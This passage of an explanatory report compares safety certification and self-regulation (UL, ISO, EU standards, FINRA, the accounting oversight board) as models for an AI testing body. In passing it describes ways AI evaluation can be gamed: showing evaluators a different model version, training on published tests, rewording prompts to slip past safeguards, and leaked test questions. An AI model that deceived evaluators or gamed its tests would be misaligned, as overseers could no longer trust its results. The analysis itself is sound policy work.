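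The problem came to light only after Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, acquired Federal Pacific in 1979 and ran its own tests. In July 1980, Reliance announced that Federal Pacific seemed to have obtained the UL labels for most of its breakers "through improper practices" (Reliance Electric, 1980). Reliance stopped shipping the suspect breakers and notified the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods. UL reportedly withdrew its listing from almost the whole product line for a time.

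The CPSC investigated for more than two years. Its contractor tested 122 two-pole breakers, the kind that protects a clothes dryer. At 135% of the rated current, 51% failed when the current ran through one pole at a time, and 25% failed when it ran through both. Reliance maintained that the failures would not create a hazard in normal household use.

In March 1983 the CPSC (1983) closed the case, saying it could not link the breaker failures to a serious risk of injury. Finding out whether there was a link would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's whole budget that year was $34 million. Many people took the closing of the case to mean that the breakers were safe. In 2011 the CPSC added a note to its announcement explaining that it had never decided whether they were.

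Reliance also fought to keep the CPSC's records private after members of the public asked for them in 1984. In *Reliance Electric Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1991), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent much of the case back to the CPSC because the agency had not explained why it considered the disputed records accurate.

In 2002, well over a decade after Federal Pacific left the breaker business, a New Jersey court found that the company had committed consumer fraud. Some homeowners could claim up to three times the cost of replacing their breakers, according to the class action notice in InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*.

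Aronstein, an engineer who had worked on the CPSC's tests, later helped test more than 2,400 Stab-Lok breakers from homes across the country. Of 718 ordinary two-pole breakers, about 40% failed at 135% of their rated current, and 8% jammed or failed even at 200%. Breakers made in the early 1980s, when UL was supervising production more closely, also did badly. Aronstein estimates that the defects lead to about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. These estimates are rough because they combine failure rates with national fire statistics instead of relying on investigations of each fire, but the fraud is well established without them.

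UL was vulnerable to deception because it watched tests that the manufacturer controlled. An AI company could fool an outside evaluator in much the same way, for instance by demonstrating a different version of a model from the one it sells. The factories UL inspects still run many of their own tests, although inspectors can send samples to UL's laboratories. For workplace products, UL also checks each year that the factory keeps its quality staff separate from its production staff.

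### UL's results and its move to the stock market

It is hard to say how many fires UL has prevented. In its own histories, UL counts the standards it has written, more than 1,700, but this measures its work rather than the fires prevented. UL (2019) recounts that in 1922, almost three decades after Merrill's first test, the insurers' association was dismayed to find that its fire-prevention work had not brought losses under control. This is little evidence of UL's effect, since electricity was spreading quickly at the time.

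Aronstein estimates that the rate of electrical fires is about 20% higher in homes with Federal Pacific breakers than in homes whose breakers work properly. For this product at least, meeting the standard appears to reduce electrical fires.

Legally, the UL mark guarantees less than buyers may assume. A homeowner sued Resideo and Honeywell over an alarm sold as "UL Listed", alleging that it did not meet UL's standards. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the misrepresentation claims in *Badalamenti v. Resideo Technologies, Inc.*, reasoning that the phrase means only that UL certified the product, not that UL was right to do so. The judge also worried that manufacturers would interfere in UL's work if they were liable for its mistakes. That concern is sensible, but the ruling leaves buyers with little recourse based on the label when a certifier makes an honest mistake.

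UL was a nonprofit for most of its history. It turned its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012, and in 2022 it split into three organisations: a nonprofit for research, another for standards, and UL Solutions for testing and certification. UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024 and pays a quarterly dividend.

UL can be criticised for having shareholders who want more business from the manufacturers it is supposed to judge. But manufacturers were already paying UL when it was a nonprofit, and Federal Pacific deceived it then. In UL's defence, a separate organisation now writes the standards, and OSHA's independence rule applies regardless of who owns the laboratory. The *Badalamenti* judge thought UL's independence was part of why New Jersey relies on it. SAFA's founders could make SAFA a nonprofit, but UL's history suggests this alone would not make its tests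 reliable.

### Applying UL's method to AI

UL certification assumes that a product stays the same after testing, so UL visits factories to check that the manufacturer hasn't quietly switched to a cheaper part. This kind of check is easier for an AI model, because every copy can be identical and a digital fingerprint of the file would show whether it is the version that passed. But developers update their models often, and customers connect them to new tools and give them new instructions, so a certificate could be out of date within weeks.

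Tests of AI models are also less repeatable than tests of electrical products. Two competent laboratories should agree on whether a circuit breaker trips, but a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a small change of wording may get past its safeguards. UL can publish its standard because a heater cannot be trained on the test, as a model can.

Testers also have to decide which failures are dangerous. Engineers understand how an overheated wire starts a fire, but the CPSC still could not afford to find out whether the Stab-Lok failures were hurting people. AI evaluators can learn from real hacking incidents, such as the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. They have much less evidence for biological weapons, where the disaster they want to prevent has not happened.

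UL has nevertheless moved into AI. Its autonomy standard, UL 4600, dates from 2020 and covers products such as self-driving cars. It calls for a safety case from the developer, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. On 31 October 2025 UL published UL 3115, for products with built-in AI. It covers areas including robustness, privacy, fairness and security. Early certificates went to an energy management system from Qcells and to a platform called Omniconn, according to AllMind AI's *UL Solutions rolls out a new standard to fill a gap*.

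So far, UL's AI certification involves much less testing than its work on heaters. In *Building Trust in AI*, a May 2026 interview published by UL Solutions, the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said that UL was certifying products entirely through document review. Each certificate applies to one version of a product and one use, and Slone said that UL does not declare AI safe in general. A review of the manufacturer's documents would be poor protection against another Federal Pacific. UL 3115 is also not designed to test whether a general-purpose frontier model could help someone make a pathogen.

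### AI insurance and AIUC-1

Unlike the fire insurers who backed UL, AI insurers have few past claims to learn from, and many general insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Older policies often covered AI losses by default because they did not mention AI, the law firm Fenwick explains. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. By July more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

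These exclusions might eventually encourage testing. A company that loses its cover may look for a specialist insurer, which can demand an audit before selling a policy. But the company may also go without insurance.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is counting on the specialist market. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its standard, AIUC-1, is for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a business. According to LRQA, an assurance firm that works with AIUC-1, auditors review a company's policies and safeguards, and the agents undergo thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The attacks include attempts to bypass safeguards and insert malicious instructions.

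InsurTech Insights reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get an insurance policy for its agents based on AIUC-1, after more than 5,000 simulations. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit, announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. If corporate buyers start to require that mark, it could begin to work as UL's does.

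Attacking a working agent every few months is a much better check than reading documents about it. The business arrangement is less reassuring, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that they would lose money by certifying a bad agent. That is a good answer as long as AIUC keeps a substantial share of the risk instead of passing most of it to other insurers.

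Insurance of this kind suits losses that are fairly small and frequent, such as a customer-service agent promising refunds that the company does not owe. An insurer can learn from these losses and adjust its prices, which it cannot do after a single catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. Nuclear insurers faced the same problem.

Buyers cannot be relied on to demand safety tests for frontier models. A bank will want to know whether an agent might leak its customers' data, but it has less reason to care whether the underlying model could help a stranger build a weapon. For electrical wiring, local inspectors stepped in to protect people who had no say in what the electrician bought. The federal government could do something similar by refusing to buy frontier models that no recognised evaluator had tested.

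## ISO standards and the companies that certify against them

For most of its history, Underwriters Laboratories wrote safety standards, tested products against them and issued the mark itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based network of national standards bodies, writes standards, but private companies audit against them and national accreditation bodies check the auditors. A company described as "ISO certified" has been certified by one of these private companies. ISO (2020) states in a handbook for its committee members that it does not certify anyone, even against its best-known standards, ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on environmental management.

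SAFA would reportedly write standards and also decide who is qualified to audit against them. The ISO system gives those two jobs to different organisations.

### From standard to certificate

A company that wants a certificate buys the standard, sets up the procedures it requires and hires a certification body. Its auditors read the company's documents first, then interview staff and sample records to check whether employees follow the procedures. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter annual audits in between.

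An accreditation body supervises certifiers by reviewing their files and sitting in on some of their audits, and it can suspend or withdraw their accreditation for poor work. In January 2026 Britain's accreditation body accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies against ISO's main AI management standard, the first such approval under its scheme, according to the think tank CEPA.

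Writing ISO standards and certifying companies against them can overlap. BSI helps write the standards as Britain's member of ISO, and it also sells audits against them. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, and a customer who sees only the certificate may not notice.

### How ISO makes a standard

Each country has one member in ISO, and the US member is ANSI. ISO works on information technology with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a sister organisation for electrical standards, which is why their AI standards carry both names. Their joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards.

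A standard begins as a proposal, and committee members vote on whether to take it up. Experts then write a draft, which the committee circulates and revises until it reaches consensus. Consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point, so it doesn't require unanimity. All ISO members then have three months to comment and vote on the text, as ISO explains, and a final vote may follow. A draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it.

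Developing an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months, depending on the schedule the committee chooses. AI companies move much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and had reached GPT-5.6 by the summer of 2026. A standard begun when GPT-5 came out would appear in February 2027 on the shortest schedule and in August 2028 on the longest. Hassabis wanted to revise the tests for frontier models about every three months, or about six times in the 18 months ISO needs for its quickest standard.

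ISO has faster routes for producing a standard, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. Roberts and Ziosi warn that these routes are still slow compared with the pace of AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape standards in their own favour.

They conclude that ISO should write standards for well-understood matters, such as how a company manages risk, and leave detailed test methods to AI safety institutes and industry groups. Their case study was fairness in language models, where people disagree about values as well as measurements, so agreement might be easier to reach on hacking tests. But ISO would take just as long to write either kind of test, which is reason enough not to wait for it to write tests for frontier models.

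ISO's slowness is harder to defend because some interested groups have little part in the process. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries were underrepresented. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. A committee on the shortest schedule would finish before then. Countries vote, but a multinational can place employees on several national committees. OpenAI and some other leading AI developers were largely absent, apparently because they saw little reason to learn the procedures. An ISO standard for frontier models might therefore reflect the views of older technology companies more than those of the companies that build the models.

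### NIST's preliminary drafts

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is trying to shorten the drafting stage. Under a pilot project announced in March 2025, its staff pick a topic, publish an outline, collect public comments and write a "zero draft", which NIST submits to a private standards body as a proposal. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes the text as entering the formal process "at an advanced stage", so the committee should have less to write and fewer basic disagreements to settle.

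This could also change who has influence. Kris Shrishak, who took part in European work on AI standards, told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) that drafting often starts from an empty page. A company that already has an internal policy can then offer it as the first text, and everyone else has to argue against it. A draft built from public comments would reduce that advantage.

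However, the project cannot shorten the votes, and NIST itself has not been quick. Its first full draft, on how developers should document models and datasets, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the announcement. The other draft, on testing, was still an outline at the end of that month. NIST says it will offer a general framework and will not focus on specific test methods, which frontier testing needs most.

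### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers

ISO and IEC published their main AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It describes how a company should manage its AI work, not what an AI system must or must not be able to do. The company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from, and the company may leave some out if it explains why.

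If a developer decided that its model's hacking ability was an acceptable risk, the auditor would check that someone with authority made the decision, followed the company's own method and kept a record, but would not try to hack anything with the model. As CEPA points out, a certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

Because models change so often, some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought it might be better to certify the company than the model.

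A companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025. The general rules for companies that audit management systems already require impartiality. The new standard adds that auditors must know enough about AI to judge what they see, and that certifiers must give them enough time. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so its auditors worked under only the general rules.

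CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. Some of these certificates cover only part of a company's AI work, so buyers need to check what each one covers.

ISO/IEC 42001 could give the auditors hired under the White House accord a common starting point. The standard would not be enough on its own, because it lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

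### Whether certified companies perform better

Nobody yet knows whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, written for NIST, Lane (2026) finds no shared method for measuring whether AI standards increase innovation or trust. The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, which covers how a factory manages its effects on the environment but sets no limit on pollution.

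In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, and found that those certified to ISO 14001 cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The "weak sword" of the title is the standard's enforcement, which relies on outside audits but does not require a facility to publish the results.

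Well-run factories may be more likely to seek a certificate in the first place. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this by modelling which facilities joined and accounting for each one's past emissions and compliance, and the result held up. But their correction depends on its assumptions, and the factories reported their own emissions.

Philippe Barla's 2007 study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec found that, after certification, mills discharged about 9% less of the organic waste that uses up oxygen in rivers. Their discharges of suspended solids and waste water did not fall, and the effect of certification differed from mill to mill.

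Together, these studies suggest that management certificates can bring a modest improvement on average. That is weak support for relying on ISO/IEC 42001 to prevent a rare disaster, because an average improvement across thousands of factories is little evidence of how the worst one performs.

Researchers could do this work because American law requires many factories to report their emissions whether or not they hold a certificate. AI has no comparable record. Regular public test results from CAISI would have started one, although there are too few frontier developers for a statistical study like Potoski and Prakash's.

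### European standards with legal force

In the European Union, following a private standard can count as following the law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks a recognised standards body to write a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission approves the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then "harmonised", and the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. The EU has used this system since 1985 for products such as toys and medical devices.

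The AI Act of 2024 relies on harmonised standards for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, workplaces and critical infrastructure. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. According to the blog adamleonsmith, the delay was due to the complexity of the task, the need for agreement in an unusually large committee, and legal requirements that no existing standard covered.

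In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the final vote. If it did, the committee would leave comments from the enquiry for the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). A serious flaw found during the enquiry might therefore not be fixed until after the standard came into use.

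On 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone parts of the AI Act so that the standards could be ready, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts.

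CEN and CENELEC published the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026. On 19 October, more than three years after the original request, the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported. The other standards were still unfinished that month. The Commission has also proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

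An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same legal benefit. The European Commission ruled that standard unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement because its purpose and its idea of risk were too different from the Act's. In ISO's management standards, risk mainly means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its goals, so a company can manage it well and still cause the harm to people's health, safety and rights that the AI Act is concerned with.

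None of this yet covers frontier models, which the AI Act treats separately as general-purpose models. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for them. It points developers to a code of practice, but European Parliament Research notes that following the code does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

The final public review may be the most useful part of the European system for SAFA. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, or write its own specifications if the private bodies fail. SAFA's standards would face no such check unless a law assigned that job to a public agency, as some American state laws that refer to standards might.

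### Who writes the European standards

Outsiders cannot easily find out who belongs to JTC 21, the committee that writes AI standards for CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what members can reveal about one another's identity or employer.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online and found 143 people who said they took part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55% of the total. Another 16% came from academia and think tanks, and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced much the same opinion and turned out to "all have the same line manager".

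The European Commission disputes the claim that industry dominates, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Neither figure is reliable, because the campaigners counted only people who advertised their role, and the questionnaire's results are on a private platform. Some of the independent experts may also be consultants, whom the campaigners counted with business.

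The Commission argues that it needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both points are fair, but neither explains why employers' names should be secret. The Commission says it has no official data on those employers. The campaigners complained, and after an inquiry the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to be more open about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

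Industry influence on SAFA would be less hidden, since the three companies behind it are publicly known. SAFA could still do better than JTC 21 by publishing the name and employer of everyone who drafts a standard.

### Notified bodies and the PIP breast implants

For riskier products, EU law also requires a check by a "notified body", usually a private certifier that a national government has designated. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, so notified bodies will mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

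The system's worst known failure involved breast implants. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. At least 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. Its auditors visited the company eight times, always with notice, and staff hid the evidence before they arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not inspect PIP's business records or test the implants.

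After surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing, the French medicines regulator inspected what was in PIP's factory and uncovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too and that testing implants was not part of its job. The EU's highest court largely accepted the second point in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), ruling that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. German courts rejected the patient's claim in that case, but a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light.

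PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, much as Federal Pacific had deceived UL. Unlike UL, TÜV Rheinland worked under a public law and a government's designation, but the law required too little of it, so it did not look any harder. The EU has since required notified bodies for medical devices to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

An AI auditor could make surprise checks far more often and at little cost. It could open an ordinary customer account without telling the developer and run its tests on the model the public is using.

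## Self-regulation of brokers and auditors in American finance

UL and the companies that certify against ISO standards can withdraw a certificate, but they cannot fine a manufacturer or bar it from its trade. FINRA is a private nonprofit, but it can fine American brokers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers, and bar them from the business. It is the model for Demis Hassabis's AI testing body. American accountants used a milder kind of self-regulation, in which firms reviewed one another's work, until Congress replaced it in 2002.

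### How FINRA makes and enforces a rule

A firm that wants to trade securities for the American public must register with the SEC and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. FINRA has about 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered staff, according to its annual financial report (2026).

If FINRA wants dealers to report their trades faster, its staff consult the members and draft a rule. Its board, which has more public than industry representatives, approves the draft. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to allow it. The SEC can decide quickly. In April 1996, FINRA's predecessor filed a plan to reorganise its powers, and the SEC temporarily approved it the next day (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval*, 1996). Once a rule takes effect, every member must follow it, including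 those that objected.

FINRA scans about 885 billion market events on an average day for signs of manipulation. In 2025 its examiners carried out 970 routine examinations of firms chosen by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations that had a specific cause. Members must hand over records and answer questions, and FINRA can bar a broker for refusing. It has no such power over outsiders and cannot send anyone to prison. It referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement in 2025.

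Brokers settle most disciplinary cases. If a broker fights the charge, a hearing officer employed by FINRA usually hears the case with two people from the industry, and they follow published guidelines in setting any penalty. The broker can appeal to a council of industry and outside members, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the business, suspended 235 and expelled one firm. It has been harder for FINRA to expel firms quickly since 2024, when an appeals court temporarily stopped it from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

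Regulating brokers takes a large organisation. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, down from 4,200 a year earlier. It spent $1.72 billion in 2025, roughly 170 times CAISI's annual budget. Most of the money comes from fees on members. For 2026, FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.62 billion and lower expenses.

Fines are a small part of FINRA's income. The annual report puts them at $77.6 million for 2025, while FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives $74.2 million. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets pay, so that staff have no financial reason to impose them. It may spend them on purposes such as investor education and new technology. In 2025, after heavy trading brought in more fees than expected, the board approved $150 million in rebates to members, about twice what FINRA collected in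 fines.

### The powers Congress gave it

FINRA's authority goes back to the Maloney Act of 1938, which extended self-regulation from the stock exchanges to dealers who traded outside them. The dealers formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted industry to take the lead in regulation while the government stood ready to intervene.

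Membership in the NASD was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because the law let the NASD forbid its members to give outside dealers the discounts they gave one another. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change self-regulators' rules and to review their penalties. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, writes that the agency went from holding its power in reserve to "standing in the room". In 1983 Congress required nearly all brokers to join the NASD. In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's members to form FINRA.

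Federal law requires brokers to join FINRA, gives its rules their force and provides a right of appeal. It also lets the SEC punish FINRA for failing to enforce those rules. The industry supplies most of the money, considerable expertise and some of the people who judge cases. Without the statute, a broker facing a large fine could resign from FINRA and keep trading.

The law keeps almost all brokers outside FINRA out of the market, so investors have little chance to choose one. Supporters of an AI version sometimes overlook this. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, predicts that nobody would use an AI product made outside a self-regulator's standards, just as no investor would use a broker outside FINRA. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' existing safety group, has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervisor, as an article in Lawfare points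 out. According to current reports, SAFA would also lack all three.

### How the NASD protected Nasdaq's dealers

In the early 1990s the NASD owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market. Nasdaq's dealers quoted one price at which they would buy a share and a higher one at which they would sell it. The difference, called the spread, was part of their pay. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competition could have pushed the spread down to 12.5 cents. But in many stocks the dealers quoted only even eighths, such as $20¼ and $20½ but never $20⅜, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the quoted price and sold them straight away would lose at least $250, rather than as little as $125.

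In August 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had known enough since 1990 to investigate. At a meeting in June 1990, a member of the NASD's trading committee called the practice an "ethic" of the market, and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread could expect telephone calls asking why. The committee left the matter to a trade association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive described the peer pressure in a memo and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The memo went to the NASD's top managers, who did not investigate.

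Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, exposed the pattern from trading data. In a follow-up paper with Jeffrey Harris, they found that dealers in Microsoft, Cisco and several other heavily traded stocks began using odd eighths almost immediately after newspapers reported the study in May 1994, and that spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The NASD, the self-regulator, had not tried to bring about this change in four years. It responded to the study with public denials and paid for research to discredit it. The SEC found that one of the NASD's research contracts let it block publication of an outside economist's results for $1,000.

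The SEC blamed the dealers' influence inside the NASD. Committees made up largely of industry members decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged it. The NASD ran special examinations of small firms that used an automated trading system the dealers disliked. Those firms filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to trade at their own quoted prices, and an NASD committee dismissed most of them. The NASD brought six formal cases against the larger firms for such refusals between 1991 and 1994, and 13 in 1995, once it knew the SEC was concerned.

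The dealers also influenced who could join the NASD. In New York, its committees delayed applications from firms likely to use the automated system and imposed conditions that were not in the rules. This is a closer precedent for Aidan Gomez's complaint about SAFA than the rating agencies he cites. The NASD was a self-regulator whose established members used its admission process against newcomers, and SAFA would decide which auditors qualify.

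The NASD accepted a censure without admitting the findings. It put Nasdaq and its regulatory work into separate subsidiaries, gave outsiders a majority on its main board, and agreed to end the committees' control over which cases staff could bring. It also committed $100 million over five years to better surveillance and more staff. This outcome depended on the SEC's legal powers. Its investigators subpoenaed the dealers' telephone recordings, listened to thousands of hours of them, and took testimony from NASD officers. No agency has a comparable duty to investigate SAFA.

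### Missed frauds and repeat offenders

Despite the reforms, FINRA missed two of the largest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that FINRA and the NASD had examined regularly. His fraud was in a separate business managing clients' money, which was outside FINRA's authority, but a committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners had missed chances to notice it. The committee was more critical of the response to Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. The NASD received credible warnings about the certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005 but failed to follow them up properly, partly because staff doubted that the certificates were securities it could regulate.

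The SEC also failed to catch Madoff. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years but never took the basic step of checking whether his trades existed. A public supervisor was needed to correct the NASD in 1996, but a second layer of oversight did not help with Madoff because neither layer looked.

The best evidence on everyday misconduct comes from FINRA's public database of brokers' records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used it to follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new offence. Around half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA's discipline evidently leaves many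 repeat offenders at work. But outsiders could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes the records, and nothing similar exists for AI developers.

FINRA's disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) describes a steady fall over a decade. But the law firm also found that the total of fines, repayments to customers and surrendered profits rose 77% to $154 million, so FINRA may be bringing fewer but larger cases.

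FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA is moving certain members from one examination every four years to one every six, and that advance notice is now standard. At a congressional hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called FINRA's rule changes a "path towards securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026). The witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent and the SEC to watch it more closely.

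### Accountants who reviewed one another

Auditors check a public company's accounts and give an opinion on whether investors can rely on them. From 1977, the American firms that did this work reviewed one another every three years under a programme run by their professional institute. The reviewing firm read the files from a sample of audits and reported on whether the other firm's quality controls worked. A panel of outsiders, the Public Oversight Board, oversaw the programme, but it had no power to punish anyone and was funded by the profession. In 2000, the panel wanted special reviews of whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, but the institute's members declined to pay for them.

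None of the largest firms ever failed a review. They reviewed one another, so a firm that wrote a harsh report could receive one in return. Enron, an energy company that had used partnerships to hide debts, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. About a month after the bankruptcy, Andersen's latest reviewer, Deloitte, gave it a clean report.

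A second huge accounting fraud, at the telephone company WorldCom, came to light in June 2002. The next month Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which no senator voted against. Legally the board is a private nonprofit, like FINRA, but the accounting firms do not run it. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, only two of whom may be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so the firms under inspection cannot cut off the funds as they did in 2000. Politicians can still cut off the funds, and in 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board.

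The board's inspectors visit the biggest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They choose a sample of audits and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In their first, limited inspections in 2003, they found significant problems at all four remaining large firms, which had been passing peer reviews for years.

Inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many audits. The share of inspected audits with such deficiencies rose from 34% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, it was 20% in 2024. Inspectors pick difficult audits, so these figures overstate how common bad work is, and a deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Even so, the figures show that peer review must have missed a great deal of bad work.

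There is also evidence that inspection improves audits. Some foreign governments used to keep the board's inspectors out. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not, all of whom audited foreign companies listed in the United States. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but this is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

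The board has also failed to keep its inspection plans secret. KPMG, one of the four large firms, hired several of the board's employees and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff reviewed and altered the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Secret AI tests could leak in the same way, since developers would most like to hire the people who know the questions.

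An AI tester could copy one of the accounting board's practices almost unchanged. The board publishes its findings about individual audits without naming the clients, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. An AI tester could likewise give a developer time to repair a dangerous weakness, with a warning that it will describe the weakness publicly if the developer does not repair it.

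### Would a FINRA for AI work?

The idea was circulating before Hassabis wrote about it. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recounts proposing a federally supervised self-regulator for AI in April 2026, and Google published a version in June.

Finance has far more firms to regulate than frontier AI does. FINRA can usually find judges who do not compete directly with the accused broker, and losing one firm out of 3,200 hardly affects investors. Only six companies signed the White House accord, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. Rivals on a disciplinary panel would have an interest in delaying a competitor's model, or in treating it leniently because their own models would be judged next.

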